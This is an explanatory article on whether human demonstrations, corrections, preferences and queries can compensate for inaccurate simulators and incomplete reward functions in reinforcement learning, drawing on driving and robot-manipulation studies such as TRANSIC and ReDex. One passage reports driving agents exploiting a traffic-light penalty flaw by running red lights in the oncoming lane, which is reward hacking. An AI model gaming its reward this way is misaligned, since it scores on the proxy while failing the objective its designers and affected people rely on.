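# Whether human guidance can make up for flawed simulators and reward functions in reinforcement learning

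## The parts of a simulated training task and the ways people can guide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers use it for board games, robots, traffic lights and self-driving cars. Trial and error is slow and dangerous in the physical world, so the agent usually trains in a simulator. Someone also has to write a reward function, which assigns the rewards and is the agent's only indication of what the task is. The simulator and the reward function are both simplifications. If the simulator leaves out rain or the reward function leaves out stop signs, an agent that drives well in training may drive badly on the road. Researchers have tried to repair such failures with human guidance, in which people show the agent what to do, correct it,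 compare or score its behaviour, or answer its queries. How much this guidance can help depends on which part of the training task is flawed.

### A driving agent for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving agents for Tartu, a mid-sized Estonian city where they want to put one in a real car. Their simulator has a map with 436 km of lanes and advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Reinforcement learning treats such a set-up as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a few parts.

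The state is the full situation at one moment, including where every vehicle and pedestrian is, how fast each moves, and what colour each traffic light shows. The agent receives only an observation of it. In Tartu, this covers the nearest 63 objects and 200 pieces of road within 100 m, along with facts about the agent's own vehicle, such as its speed and next two waypoints. An action is one of 13 steering angles paired with one of 7 levels of acceleration or braking. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, so it includes both the physics of the car and the behaviour of other road users.

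The reward is the number the agent receives after a step. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. A collision subtracts up to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s can cancel the reward from eight waypoints. Smaller terms reward keeping to the lane and penalise harsh acceleration.

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, in this case a neural network with roughly 600,000 adjustable numbers. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

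return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a waypoint fifty steps away adds 0.25 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.15, to the return, so arriving sooner gives a higher return. Training begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm runs the policy, compares the return after each action with the return it had predicted, and adjusts the network to make actions that did better than predicted more likely.

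The specification is everything the designers give the learner: what it observes, how the simulated world responds, and what earns reward. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. The written reward function is a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective.

A policy that starts at random crashes constantly, and Sisask and colleagues point out that learning to drive takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Simulation is also faster and cheaper. Gigaflow, the simulator whose approach the Tartu team followed, runs traffic 360,000 times faster than real time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports a full training run of 1.6 billion km in under ten days at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. That is about 9,500 years of driving. No person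 could watch more than a tiny fraction of it, so any human guidance has to work from that small amount.

### Where the simulator and the street differ

A driving policy is trained in one decision process, the simulator, and used in another, the street. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible mismatches between the two into observation, action, transition (how the world responds) and reward. A brake that responds late is an action mismatch in this scheme, but it can equally count as a transition mismatch. Other people's behaviour is worth separating from the rest of the transition function, because engineers can measure tyre friction on a test track, while a driver's habits depend on what the other drivers do.

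The Tartu agents have not yet driven a real car. Their weaknesses appeared in other simulators and in scenarios that the team constructed. These weaknesses include an example of each kind of mismatch.

In the simulator, the agent observes the exact position of every nearby vehicle, but on a real street, walls hide some vehicles and detectors make mistakes. This difference can leave the agent with a blind spot, where it acts unacceptably in some real situations because they look the same to it as harmless ones.

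The simulator's physics let early agents take sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, so the team limited the friction available to each vehicle. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

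Other road users present a subtler mismatch. In self-play, the training method in Tartu, one policy controls all the moving vehicles, so it learns to drive among copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one behind a stop line. No vehicles collided, but in 59% of the cases the vehicle on the main road gave way. This habit can work between two copies of one policy, but a human driver with right of way will not share it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) measured the effect by putting self-play drivers into traffic that follows fixed rules, and found that their near-zero collision rates among copies did not carry over.

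The team deliberately included no penalty in the reward for crossing the line at stop signs, because the Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same object and yield signs are far more common there. CARLA does penalise running stop signs, and the agents did so often. In 62% of the 117 violations the team reviewed, no other vehicle needed attention; in 14%, the agent failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Some agents also exploited a flaw in the traffic-light penalty by passing a red light in the oncoming lane, which is a case of reward hacking (scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective).

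Liu and colleagues measure the damage as a subtraction:

gap(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where π is the policy and ψ is one performance measure, taken in the simulator and again in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) keeps this drop in performance apart from the differences between the two environments that cause it. The distinction has a practical use, since a policy robust to a difference can do well although the difference remains. For a faulty reward the subtraction breaks down altogether, because a simulator that lacks part of the true objective cannot compute ψ_sim for it. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, ran into exactly this with traffic lights and had to compare policies on the real side only.

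### Five forms of guidance

Human input can enter learning at three points: the reward, the policy, or the data, meaning the stored experience from which the algorithm learns.

In a demonstration, a person does the task, such as driving a car, while a recorder stores each situation and the action taken. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that behavioural cloning fits the policy directly to these recordings, so that it reproduces the driver's action in the driver's situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the demonstrated actions score highest, then trains a policy on that function. The recordings can also be added to the agent's own experience as data. All three methods need someone who can do the task well, and there may be no such person for a robot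 with many joints.

To correct an agent, a person watches it drive, live or on a recording, and supplies an action in place of the agent's own. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change Δξ to a particular stretch of behaviour ξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ, whereas a demonstration refers to no earlier attempt. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both the original and the improved version exist when the correction is made on a recording, but after a live takeover nobody knows for certain what the agent would have done next.

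Live takeovers can be used as training data or as a reward signal, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-learning system of each type. HIL-SERL stores the person's actions alongside both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when the person takes over, so the person has to notice that something is going wrong but doesn't have to steer especially well.

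Preferences require less skill still. The person watches two recorded behaviours and picks the better one. In the method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), which Zhang and colleagues describe, the clips last one or two seconds and the answers train a reward function through a simple model of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R is the learned reward summed over a clip. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts that a person picks A about 73% of the time, and training adjusts the reward function until such predictions fit people's answers. People may need to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But each answer carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward function learned from comparisons can depend on features that merely accompany good behaviour.

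To give a rating, a person watches one behaviour at a time and presses a button for good or bad, or gives a score. Some algorithms use the rating as the reward. TAMER, from 2009, treats it as a judgement of everything likely to follow from an action. It learns to predict the ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, so the ratings determine the policy without a reward function. Because the person has no second clip for comparison, they have to remember their standard and apply it consistently.

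In the four forms of guidance described so far, the person can choose when to give it. When the person instead answers a request for help, the agent, or a program that monitors it, chooses the moment. The person sees the doubtful situation and responds with, for example, an action or a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. An action can become training data for the policy, and a choice between clips trains the reward model. Advice can also act directly on the policy's output, which *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) calls decision biasing. Advice used this way may determine a single decision without teaching the agent anything.

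Researchers have used human guidance in machine learning since at least 1989, when Pomerleau trained a system to imitate human behaviour. Isbell and colleagues used rewards from people in 2001, and two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues combined learning from preferences with deep neural networks in 2017, and the approach later became prominent in the training of language models.

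### How much guidance wins back

To compare such different forms of help, it is useful to ask what part of the loss each one makes good. The recovered share does this:

recovered share = (return with guidance − return from simulation alone) / (return with a full specification − return from simulation alone)

All three returns measure the true objective in the real system. Suppose a driving policy trained only in simulation earns a return of 40 on the street, and one trained on a complete specification earns 100. Guidance that raises the first policy's return to 70 recovers 30 of the missing 60 points, a share of 0.5. Guidance that lowers it to 34 has a share of −0.1. The share is sensitive to noise when there is little to recover. If simulation alone already earns 98, one point of noise in the guided policy's return changes the share by 0.5.

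The recovered share is a measure devised for this reference, not a standard one in the field. Calculating it requires knowing the true objective, which nobody fully knows outside experiments. Researchers therefore specify an objective themselves and hide part of it from the learner. Al Rafi and colleagues used a second simulator to represent the real city, with a hidden objective that could include carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, which the training simulator could not compute. They trained one policy directly on the hidden objective and reported how far every other policy fell short of that one. The recovered share is one minus the ratio of the shortfall with a remedy to the shortfall without it. The remedies in their benchmark are algorithms and do not involve human guidance.

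When the objective is known, a simulated labeler, a program that gives guidance in a person's place, can also be used. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used one because waiting for a real person can slow training too much. A program written with knowledge of the task doesn't get tired or misunderstand the question, so a share measured with one probably makes the method look better than it would with a real person.

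### Faster learning is not compensation

A guided agent can outperform an unguided one because the guidance helps it learn faster what it could have learned from the simulator and reward function alone, or because the guidance supplies something they lack. Only the second makes up for a flawed simulator or reward function, but a chart of returns after a fixed amount of training doesn't distinguish between the two.

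Potential-based shaping, which Abel and colleagues include in their framework, is a clean example of pure speed. An adviser assigns every state s a number φ(s), for instance higher the closer the car is to its destination, and each step from s to s′ earns an extra reward:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a whole drive, the potentials in these extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only terms for the first and last states. If the potential is set to zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to −φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. The agent therefore gets hints along the way without any change to which policy is best. If the reward function omits stop signs, an agent given this form of advice will still learn to drive through them, and will learn it more quickly.

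The rules of Go fully specify the task, including how the board changes after each move and who wins. Zhang and colleagues recount that an agent that learned Go from scratch outperformed an earlier one that had first imitated expert players. Imitation gave the earlier agent a head start, but the rules had no gaps for human guidance to fill.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated driving agents +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and nothing else. An agent can satisfy that reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replays of recorded human traffic, the rate of collisions that were the agent's fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Both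 versions had trained for 20 billion simulated steps, so extra practice cannot explain the difference. The recordings probably supplied driving conventions that the reward left out. However, the recorded drivers could not react to the agent, so the test does not show how it would fare among people who can.

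## Inaccurate physics, simulation-only remedies and human corrections on the real robot

In a simulator, tyres may grip slightly too well or table legs slide too easily. Such errors barely matter over one step, but they can add up over the hundreds of steps a policy takes, because each step starts where the last one ended. The real system can then end up far from where the simulator predicted. Engineers can reduce the errors by measuring the real system, training on many versions of the simulator, or learning a correction from recorded data. Robotics researchers have also tried having a person take over when the real robot goes wrong, then training the robot on those takeovers.

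### How small errors add up

Suppose the reward function is right and only the simulated physics is wrong. Running one fixed policy in the simulator and then in reality gives two expected returns. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits the difference between them:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ × δ × R_max / (1 − γ)²

V is the expected return from some starting state, and each reward lies between 0 and R_max. The error in a single step is δ, the largest total variation distance between the simulated and true probabilities of the next state. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. If the simulator gives a car on a wet bend a 2% chance of skidding and the true chance is 3%, the distance for that step is 0.01.

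The proof looks one step ahead. Both worlds give the same reward for the first step, because the state and the policy are the same. The simulator may then place up to δ of the probability on the wrong next states. No state is worth less than 0 or more than R_max / (1 − γ), so this costs at most δ × R_max / (1 − γ), multiplied by γ because it lies one step in the future. Even where the next state is right, the simulator gives a wrong value for what follows from it. If D is the largest such error over all states, then

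D ≤ γ × δ × R_max / (1 − γ) + γ × D

Moving γ × D to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can change the total reward, and the other reflects how many steps there are at which one could occur. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a similar bound by writing the whole difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors.

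With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, returns range from 0 to 100. An error of 0.001 per step then allows a difference of up to 9.9, and an error of 0.01 allows up to 99, which is almost the whole range.

That second figure overstates the danger, as Lobel and Parr showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The classical proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all there is, and it keeps going. Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that the two worlds still have in common. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

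|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The limits are now 9.0 for an error of 0.001 and 49.7 for an error of 0.01. No tighter bound can hold in general, because a simple example reaches this one. In the example, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays on its feet, and at each step it has a 1% chance of a fall from which it cannot get up. A simulator that leaves out the falls predicts a return of 100, but the robot earns about 50.

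A learner also picks the policy that scores best in the simulator, which may score well only because of the simulator's errors. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for the real system by at most twice the bound. For an error of 0.01, this limit is again nearly the whole scale.

These are worst cases, and a policy that seldom enters the badly simulated situations loses much less. Total variation is also a crude measure of a robot simulator's errors. If a simulator predicts a gripper's next position with certainty and is one millimetre out, the distance is 1, the same as if it were a metre out. The bound is more useful for showing how the possible loss grows with the length of a task. With γ at 0.9, where only the next ten steps or so count for much, the loss from an error of 0.01 is at most 8% of the scale, compared with 50% when γ is 0.99.

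### Remedies that need no human guidance

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which engineers measure the real system and set the simulator's parameters to match. This can be laborious. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recount in *TRANSIC* that one team took a four-legged robot apart to calibrate its size, mass and inertia. Measurement also helps only with quantities that the simulator can represent. Typical physics simulators, for example, cannot easily reproduce the intricate joint friction of the Franka arm, a common research robot.

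In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulator values they don't know from one training episode to the next, as with the hidden factor on the Tartu agents' steering and acceleration. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when this can succeed without data from the real system. They treat the simulator as a set of decision processes, one for each combination of unknown values such as friction and wind speed. The real system is one member of the set, but nobody knows which. The learner looks for the policy with the best average return over the set.

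That policy needs to remember its earlier actions and their effects so that it can infer the physics it is operating under. A driver who doesn't know how slippery the road is can do this by braking gently, noticing how the car responds, and adjusting. A policy that reacts only to the current state can't, so it has to settle for one compromise on every road.

Chen and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the learned policy with the best possible one for the real system over an episode of H steps, with at most 1 point available per step. If the set is finite and any two of its members differ clearly somewhere, the loss grows only as fast as the cube of log H. If the members don't differ clearly, or the set is infinite but varies smoothly enough, the loss grows roughly with the square root of H. The agent loses points while finding out which system it is in, but this matters less in longer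 episodes because it can use the answer for more steps. Leaving constants aside, a loss of √H is 10% of the available points over 100 steps and 1% over 10,000.

The result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time, so that it can recover from any early experiment. A car that discovers the ice by sliding into a ravine, for example, cannot use what it learned. Without this condition, Chen and colleagues construct a case where the loss is proportional to H.

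The other condition is that the set of simulators includes the real system's dynamics. Engineers can make this more likely by randomising more widely, but *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that this weakens the guarantee for uniform randomisation. The bound grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates makes it more than eight times as loose. The paper studies an alternative that uses recordings from the real system to concentrate the randomisation on plausible values.

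When the true effect lies outside everything that was randomised, the guarantee no longer applies. Memory may not help either, since the policy can only recognise worlds like those it trained in. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation while randomising the objects' dynamics, the controller settings and the noise. On the real hand, the policy turned over a block or a phone in 7 of 50 trials. It still coordinated its fingers, but it often let go at the wrong moment. The researchers note that repeatedly widening the ranges and retraining requires a lot of resources and may not fix a particular contact failure.

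According to Jiang and colleagues, simulation alone has produced working controllers for walking robots, quadrotors and robot hands that turn objects over in their grip. For robot arms that handle objects, they list only a few simple cases, such as pushing objects or inserting parts under restricted conditions.

Another remedy is to keep the simulator's equations and learn a correction for their errors. Engineers record the real system, subtract the simulator's predictions from the recorded behavior, and train a neural network to predict the difference. Adding the network's output to the simulator's prediction gives a corrected model. The correction can include effects that nobody listed in advance, but it is unreliable when a policy in training reaches situations unlike those recorded.

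The correction can also go into the controller, as Wang, Duan and colleagues show in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Incomplete System Dynamics*. Their method is for machines whose designers know the form of the equations of motion but not the masses and lengths. A conventional controller computes an action from the equations, and training adjusts the unknown values. A neural network, whose output starts at zero, adds a second action to the first. In a simulated test, they balanced two linked poles on a cart from starting speeds that a standard linear controller handles badly, even with the correct masses and lengths. The linear controller's total penalty was 10,400 to 11,600 (lower is better), while the better version of the combined method stayed near 720.

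The added network in that experiment learned by trial and error, so it needed a reward and an environment to practise in. TRANSIC also uses an additive correction, but the correction comes from a person.

### How TRANSIC learns from takeovers

A person watching a robot arm can see that it is about to miss a hole and steer it in without knowing whether the friction, the cameras or the motors are causing the error. Jiang and colleagues built their method on this ability and tested it on four steps in assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting the leg into its hole, and screwing it in.

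They first trained a teacher policy for each task with reinforcement learning in simulation. The teacher had information that no real robot gets, such as the exact position and speed of every object and the forces at each contact. Its actions specified how the gripper should move through space. These commands make learning easier, but turning them into motor forces requires an accurate model of the arm's mass and friction, so the behaviour transfers badly to a real robot.

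The researchers therefore trained a student to imitate the teacher and used it as the base policy. They recorded 10,000 successful teacher runs per task and converted every action to a set of joint positions, which a real arm can follow much as the simulated one does. The student's inputs were limited to what a real robot can observe, which is its own joints and a cloud of 768 points in space like those from depth cameras. Training a policy directly with reinforcement learning on the same inputs and outputs had shown no progress after seven days, while training a teacher and then a student took about three.

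Next they ran the base policy on a real arm with an operator watching. Before each step, the operator indicated on a keyboard whether to intervene. If so, the operator steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held device that controls movement and rotation, and then returned control to the policy. The operator chose to intervene about a fifth of the time. Over 227 runs, the team recorded 62 corrections for pushing the tabletop, 434 for grasping, 489 for inserting and 58 for screwing.

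A residual policy then learned from these recordings. Its target was the difference between the arm's joint positions before and after a correction, and it received the base policy's action as well as the robot's observations. The base policy itself stayed frozen. A gate, which is a classifier trained on the same recordings, learned to predict when the operator would have stepped in. Without an operator, the robot acts by the rule

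action = base action + g × residual action

where g is 1 if the gate predicts an intervention and 0 otherwise. In the screwing task, the success rate was 85% with the gate and 55% with a residual policy alone. Jiang and colleagues suspect that an ungated residual learns to do almost nothing, because doing nothing was right about four-fifths of the time.

Every method had 20 trials per task on the real robot, from matched starting positions. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

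| Method | Push tabletop | Grasp leg | Insert leg | Screw in leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer from simulation | 10 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Domain randomisation and data augmentation | 35 | 60 | 15 | 35 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuning by behavioural cloning | 55 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuning by implicit Q-learning | 0 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 22.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 65 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 42.5 |
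| Intervention-weighted regression (IWR) | 65 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.3 |
| Behavioural cloning, real data only | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Recurrent behavioural cloning, real data only | 40 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning, real data only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| TRANSIC | 100 | 95 | 45 | 85 | 81.3 |

Randomisation had already raised the average from 11% to 36%. If a complete specification would have brought every task to 100%, the corrections recovered 45 of the remaining 64 points, or about 70%. The true ceiling may be lower, which would make that share higher.

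The gain varied by task. Inserting the leg took the most corrections and still failed more often than it succeeded, and TRANSIC beat IWR on that task by only one trial in twenty. The uncorrected policy's success rate on that task is also uncertain, because the paper reports it as 15% in the main comparison and 5% elsewhere. On the other three tasks, TRANSIC led every rival by at least four trials. The corrected policies also succeeded in 75% of attempts to grasp and screw the parts of a lamp they had not trained on.

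### When corrections overwrite the simulated skill

Several of the other methods also used human corrections, but had lower grasping success rates than the policy they started from. The base policy grasped the leg in 60% of trials, compared with 30% for HG-DAgger (a recovered share of −0.75) and 40% for IWR (−0.5).

HG-DAgger retrains the policy only on the steps where the human was in control. IWR also uses the robot's own steps, but gives the human ones extra weight so that both groups count equally. Both methods change the parameters that hold the skill learned in simulation. Corrections cluster around moments when something is going wrong and contain little about ordinary movements, so a network that adjusts to them can lose behaviour that worked (catastrophic forgetting). Jiang and colleagues also suspect that, with IWR, one network has trouble reproducing both the human's style of movement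 and the robot's.

A fall from 60% to 40% is only four trials in twenty and could be chance, but the researchers also varied the amount of data. IWR succeeded in 60% of trials with a quarter of the grasping corrections, 65% with half, and 40% with three quarters or all of them. Over the same range, TRANSIC rose from 65% to 95%. More human data helped when the base policy was frozen but, beyond a point, seemed to hurt when it was not.

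Despite the forgetting, HG-DAgger and IWR did somewhat better than the base policy when averaged over the four tasks. The worst result came from fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works from stored data. It raised screwing from 35% to 65% but reduced pushing and grasping to zero. A few hundred corrections can evidently do serious damage if the training method lets them change the whole policy.

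To see whether the approach depends on the kind of error, the team made five discrepancies deliberately worse. They did so on the real side:

- They moved a quarter of the points in the robot's view at random, in 60% of cases.
- They made the arm stop after 80 to 95% of each commanded movement.
- They fitted gripper fingers 9 cm shorter than the simulated ones.
- They stuck high-friction tape on the tabletop.
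- They replaced the table leg with a light bulb.

After training on corrections, TRANSIC averaged 77% across the five settings, compared with 18% for IWR, the best rival method. The same procedure thus handled errors in sensing, control, the robot's body, friction and object shape, without anyone telling the learner which error it faced. By contrast, system identification and randomisation require engineers to know which parts of the simulation are likely to be wrong.

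In other tests, replacing the learned gate with a human raised the average only from 81% to 82%, so the gate had learned when to act about as well as the operator. Removing two of the five cameras lowered the average by one point. Adding random noise to the recorded corrections lowered it by five, although artificial noise is a milder test than a real operator's mistakes.

The average success rate fell by far the most, to 55%, when the team left out a step in the simulated training. This step used 59 pairs of matching real and simulated point clouds to make the student's network respond similarly to both. The human corrections could not make up for a base policy that misinterpreted data from the real cameras.

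### What the base policy must already be able to do

Jiang and colleagues say their method requires a reasonably good policy from simulation. If the robot goes wrong from the first movement, the operator has to perform the whole task, and the corrections become a small set of demonstrations. In their comparison, the best policy trained only on real data succeeded in 22.5% of trials. The policy had to learn most of the behaviour in simulation before a few hundred corrections could fix the rest.

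A base policy that almost always fails can still be a useful starting point for human corrections. In *GeCo-SRT* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the base policies learned by imitating a motion planner in simulation, without reinforcement learning. On the real robot, they averaged 3.1% success across four tasks (picking up a cube, stacking cubes, picking up a banana and inserting a plug), with 30 trials per task. Using 60 corrected runs per task in the team's own version of TRANSIC raised the average to 38.3%, and plug insertion rose from 0 to 33.3%. A policy that gets most of a movement right but always misses at the end has the same success rate as one that gets nothing right.

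Yu and colleagues also found that results depend on which part of the policy is corrected. A residual that adjusted the action but relied on the frozen base policy's processing of the point cloud reached only 9.2%. If that processing distorts the real scene, the residual has little accurate information to use. Their own method corrects the features extracted from the point cloud and leaves the rest of the policy frozen. It describes small patches of the scene by how flat or edge-like they are, which is much the same in simulation and reality, and sends each patch to specialised sub-networks. This reached 50.0% with the same number of corrected runs. The researchers acknowledge that a method based on geometry may help less with errors in complex dynamics, so it extends TRANSIC more in perception than in physics.

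A single correction module then learned the four tasks in sequence. The average success rate, measured for each task just after the module learned it, rose to 63.3%, which suggests that part of what a person corrects in one task also applies to the next. With only ten corrected runs, cube stacking succeeded in 26.7% of trials when learned from scratch and in 40.0% when learned after the similar task of picking up a cube. It succeeded in only 16.7% when learned after plug insertion, which involves different shapes.

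Forgetting occurred in this sequence too, this time in the correction module. Freezing the base policy protects the skill learned in simulation, but later human corrections can still overwrite earlier ones. The method tries to limit this by replaying old recordings, especially those that exercise sub-networks the current task doesn't use. Cube stacking still lost an average of 72% of its success rate after the robot moved on to later tasks. Yu and colleagues report an average loss of 26.5%, but this counts the final task as zero, since no later task could cause it to be forgotten. The average loss over the other three tasks is 35%.

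Li and colleagues came to a different conclusion about freezing. In ReDex, the operator softens the joints of one or more of the robot's fingers and moves those fingers by hand while the base policy controls the others. Fingertip sensors record the force. The team adds a small offset, proportional to that force, to each corrected joint position, so that the training target includes how hard to press as well as where to go. They then train a new policy by behavioural cloning on whole successful runs, which combine the person's movements with the base policy's.

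Across two objects, this raised the number of successful flips from 7 to 43 in 50 trials (14% to 86%). In a second task, rotating a screwdriver, average progress towards a full turn rose from 26.0% to 95.3% across three screwdriver sizes. These gains closed 84% and 94% of the gap to 100%, respectively. For the block-flipping task, 30 corrected runs contained 2.4 minutes of human guidance, all of it on the thumb.

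On the same runs, Li and colleagues also trained a gated residual in the style of TRANSIC. It flipped the block in 3 of 25 trials, compared with 4 for the uncorrected policy and 20 for ReDex, and raised progress with the normal screwdriver from 26% to 42%. The gate rarely opened, even when the researchers gave corrections more weight in training. Because the thumb must let go at one particular instant, the gate has little to learn from and can't decide late. Li and colleagues describe these as reference comparisons rather than controlled ones, so the results don't show that a new policy is better than a residual in general.

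Freezing the base policy may not be the only way to prevent forgetting. The new policy trains on complete successful runs, so its data include both the coordination learned in simulation and the corrections. The researchers concede that a policy distilled from so few runs may lose some of the base policy's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. They also trained a separate policy for each object.

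Part of ReDex's gain comes from the added sense of touch, which the base policy lacked. In ten trials each with the block, policies trained on the corrected movements alone succeeded four times, and those that also observed the fingertip forces succeeded six times. Adding both the force-based targets and a smooth transition between human and robot movements raised this to nine. There were few trials, but the results fit the idea that a corrected movement leaves out some of what the person did.

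Operators can also correct too much. If they moved the thumb too far from its intended contact point on the screwdriver, the other fingers were no longer coordinated with it, and the base policy's next actions could not be used for training. A base policy therefore has to tolerate corrections. Li and colleagues suspect that domain randomisation helped here by getting the policy used to situations that differ from the ideal. If so, randomisation and human correction work together, because randomisation helps the policy carry on after a disturbance and operators correct the errors that remain.

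### Skipping the simulator

A robot that learns on its own hardware avoids the problem of inaccurate simulated physics. HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2025) combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers on the real robot, so all the experience it learns from, including the operator's, was collected under real physics.

The takeovers therefore serve different purposes in the two systems. In TRANSIC, they correct for something the simulator got wrong. In HIL-SERL, the robot could in principle discover the same thing by itself, and the person mainly saves it time and keeps it out of bad situations, so most of this help speeds up learning rather than compensating for a flaw. It may still determine whether the method is practical, since Li and colleagues give the cost of reinforcement learning on real hardware as the reason for training dexterous hands in simulation.

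Trial and error on the real robot, with a reward, can also produce better corrections than the operator's, which a residual policy cannot find by copying the operator.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) proposes a combination. The base policy stays frozen, and the operator adds a small adjustment to its action instead of replacing it. The method treats the start of each adjustment as a sign of when the base policy becomes unreliable, and the way the arm's seven joints move together as a sign of which directions are useful. The robot then learns its own corrections, but only at such moments and in those directions. In symbols, the residual is

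r = B × z

where the columns of B are directions taken from the human adjustments and z says how far to go in each. If three directions are enough, the robot has three numbers to learn at each step instead of seven, and it cannot try movements unlike any that a person used. This should make practice on hardware quicker and safer, provided that the person's corrections included the directions the task needs.

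Reinforcement learning on the real robot also needs a reward. A simulator can compute one from the exact position of every object, but in the real world someone has to judge the outcome or build a detector for it. RLIF avoids this by penalizing the robot when a human takes over. TRANSIC and ReDex need no reward after training in simulation because they learn by copying human corrections.

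## Information missing from the simulator and asking a person for help

When the robot arm in TRANSIC misses a hole, its cameras show the hole, so a correction teaches it how to move in a situation it can recognise. A simulator can also leave out something the right action depends on, and the agent may then be unable to recognise the situation. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, an agent trained in this simulator perceives an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over.

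### An ambulance that looks like any other vehicle

Suppose an ambulance is present in 2% of the situations that look the same to the agent. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for driving on when there is an ambulance, a penalty of 1 for pulling over when there isn't, and no penalty otherwise.

| Behaviour | Expected cost | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0 |
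| Always pull over | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Pull over only for ambulances | 0 | 1 |

The simulator-trained agent always drives on, because the simulator has no ambulances and driving on is the best action there. More simulated experience only makes the agent more certain of this. Outside the simulator, situations with and without an ambulance look the same to the agent, so it has to treat them alike, and the best it can do is always pull over. Memory would help only if the ambulance had changed something the agent observed earlier.

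Corrections from real roads contain the missing fact that driving on is sometimes dangerous, but they don't let the agent identify when. How much they help depends on the training method. An operator would correct the agent in 2% of these situations. If behavioural cloning picks the most common human action, the agent still always drives on. If it reproduces human actions in proportion to their frequency, the agent pulls over at random 2% of the time, at an expected cost of 1.98. The agent learns to pull over every time only if the training method takes the costs into account, and even then it recovers only about half the loss.

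To recover the rest, the agent needs information when it makes the decision, either from a new sensor or from a person who can see the road. If the agent asks a person every time and the person is always right, the only penalty is for asking. This is better than always pulling over as long as the penalty per request is less than 0.98.

### Learning where to ask

Asking every time is seldom practical, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the driving policy unchanged and train a second model to predict where it needs help. Their formal definition of a blind spot is

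B(o) = 1 if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that looks like o

where o is the agent's observation and π(o) is the action its policy chooses. A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it isn't. One bad state is enough, however rare it is. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to blind spots, because driving on always worked in the simulator.

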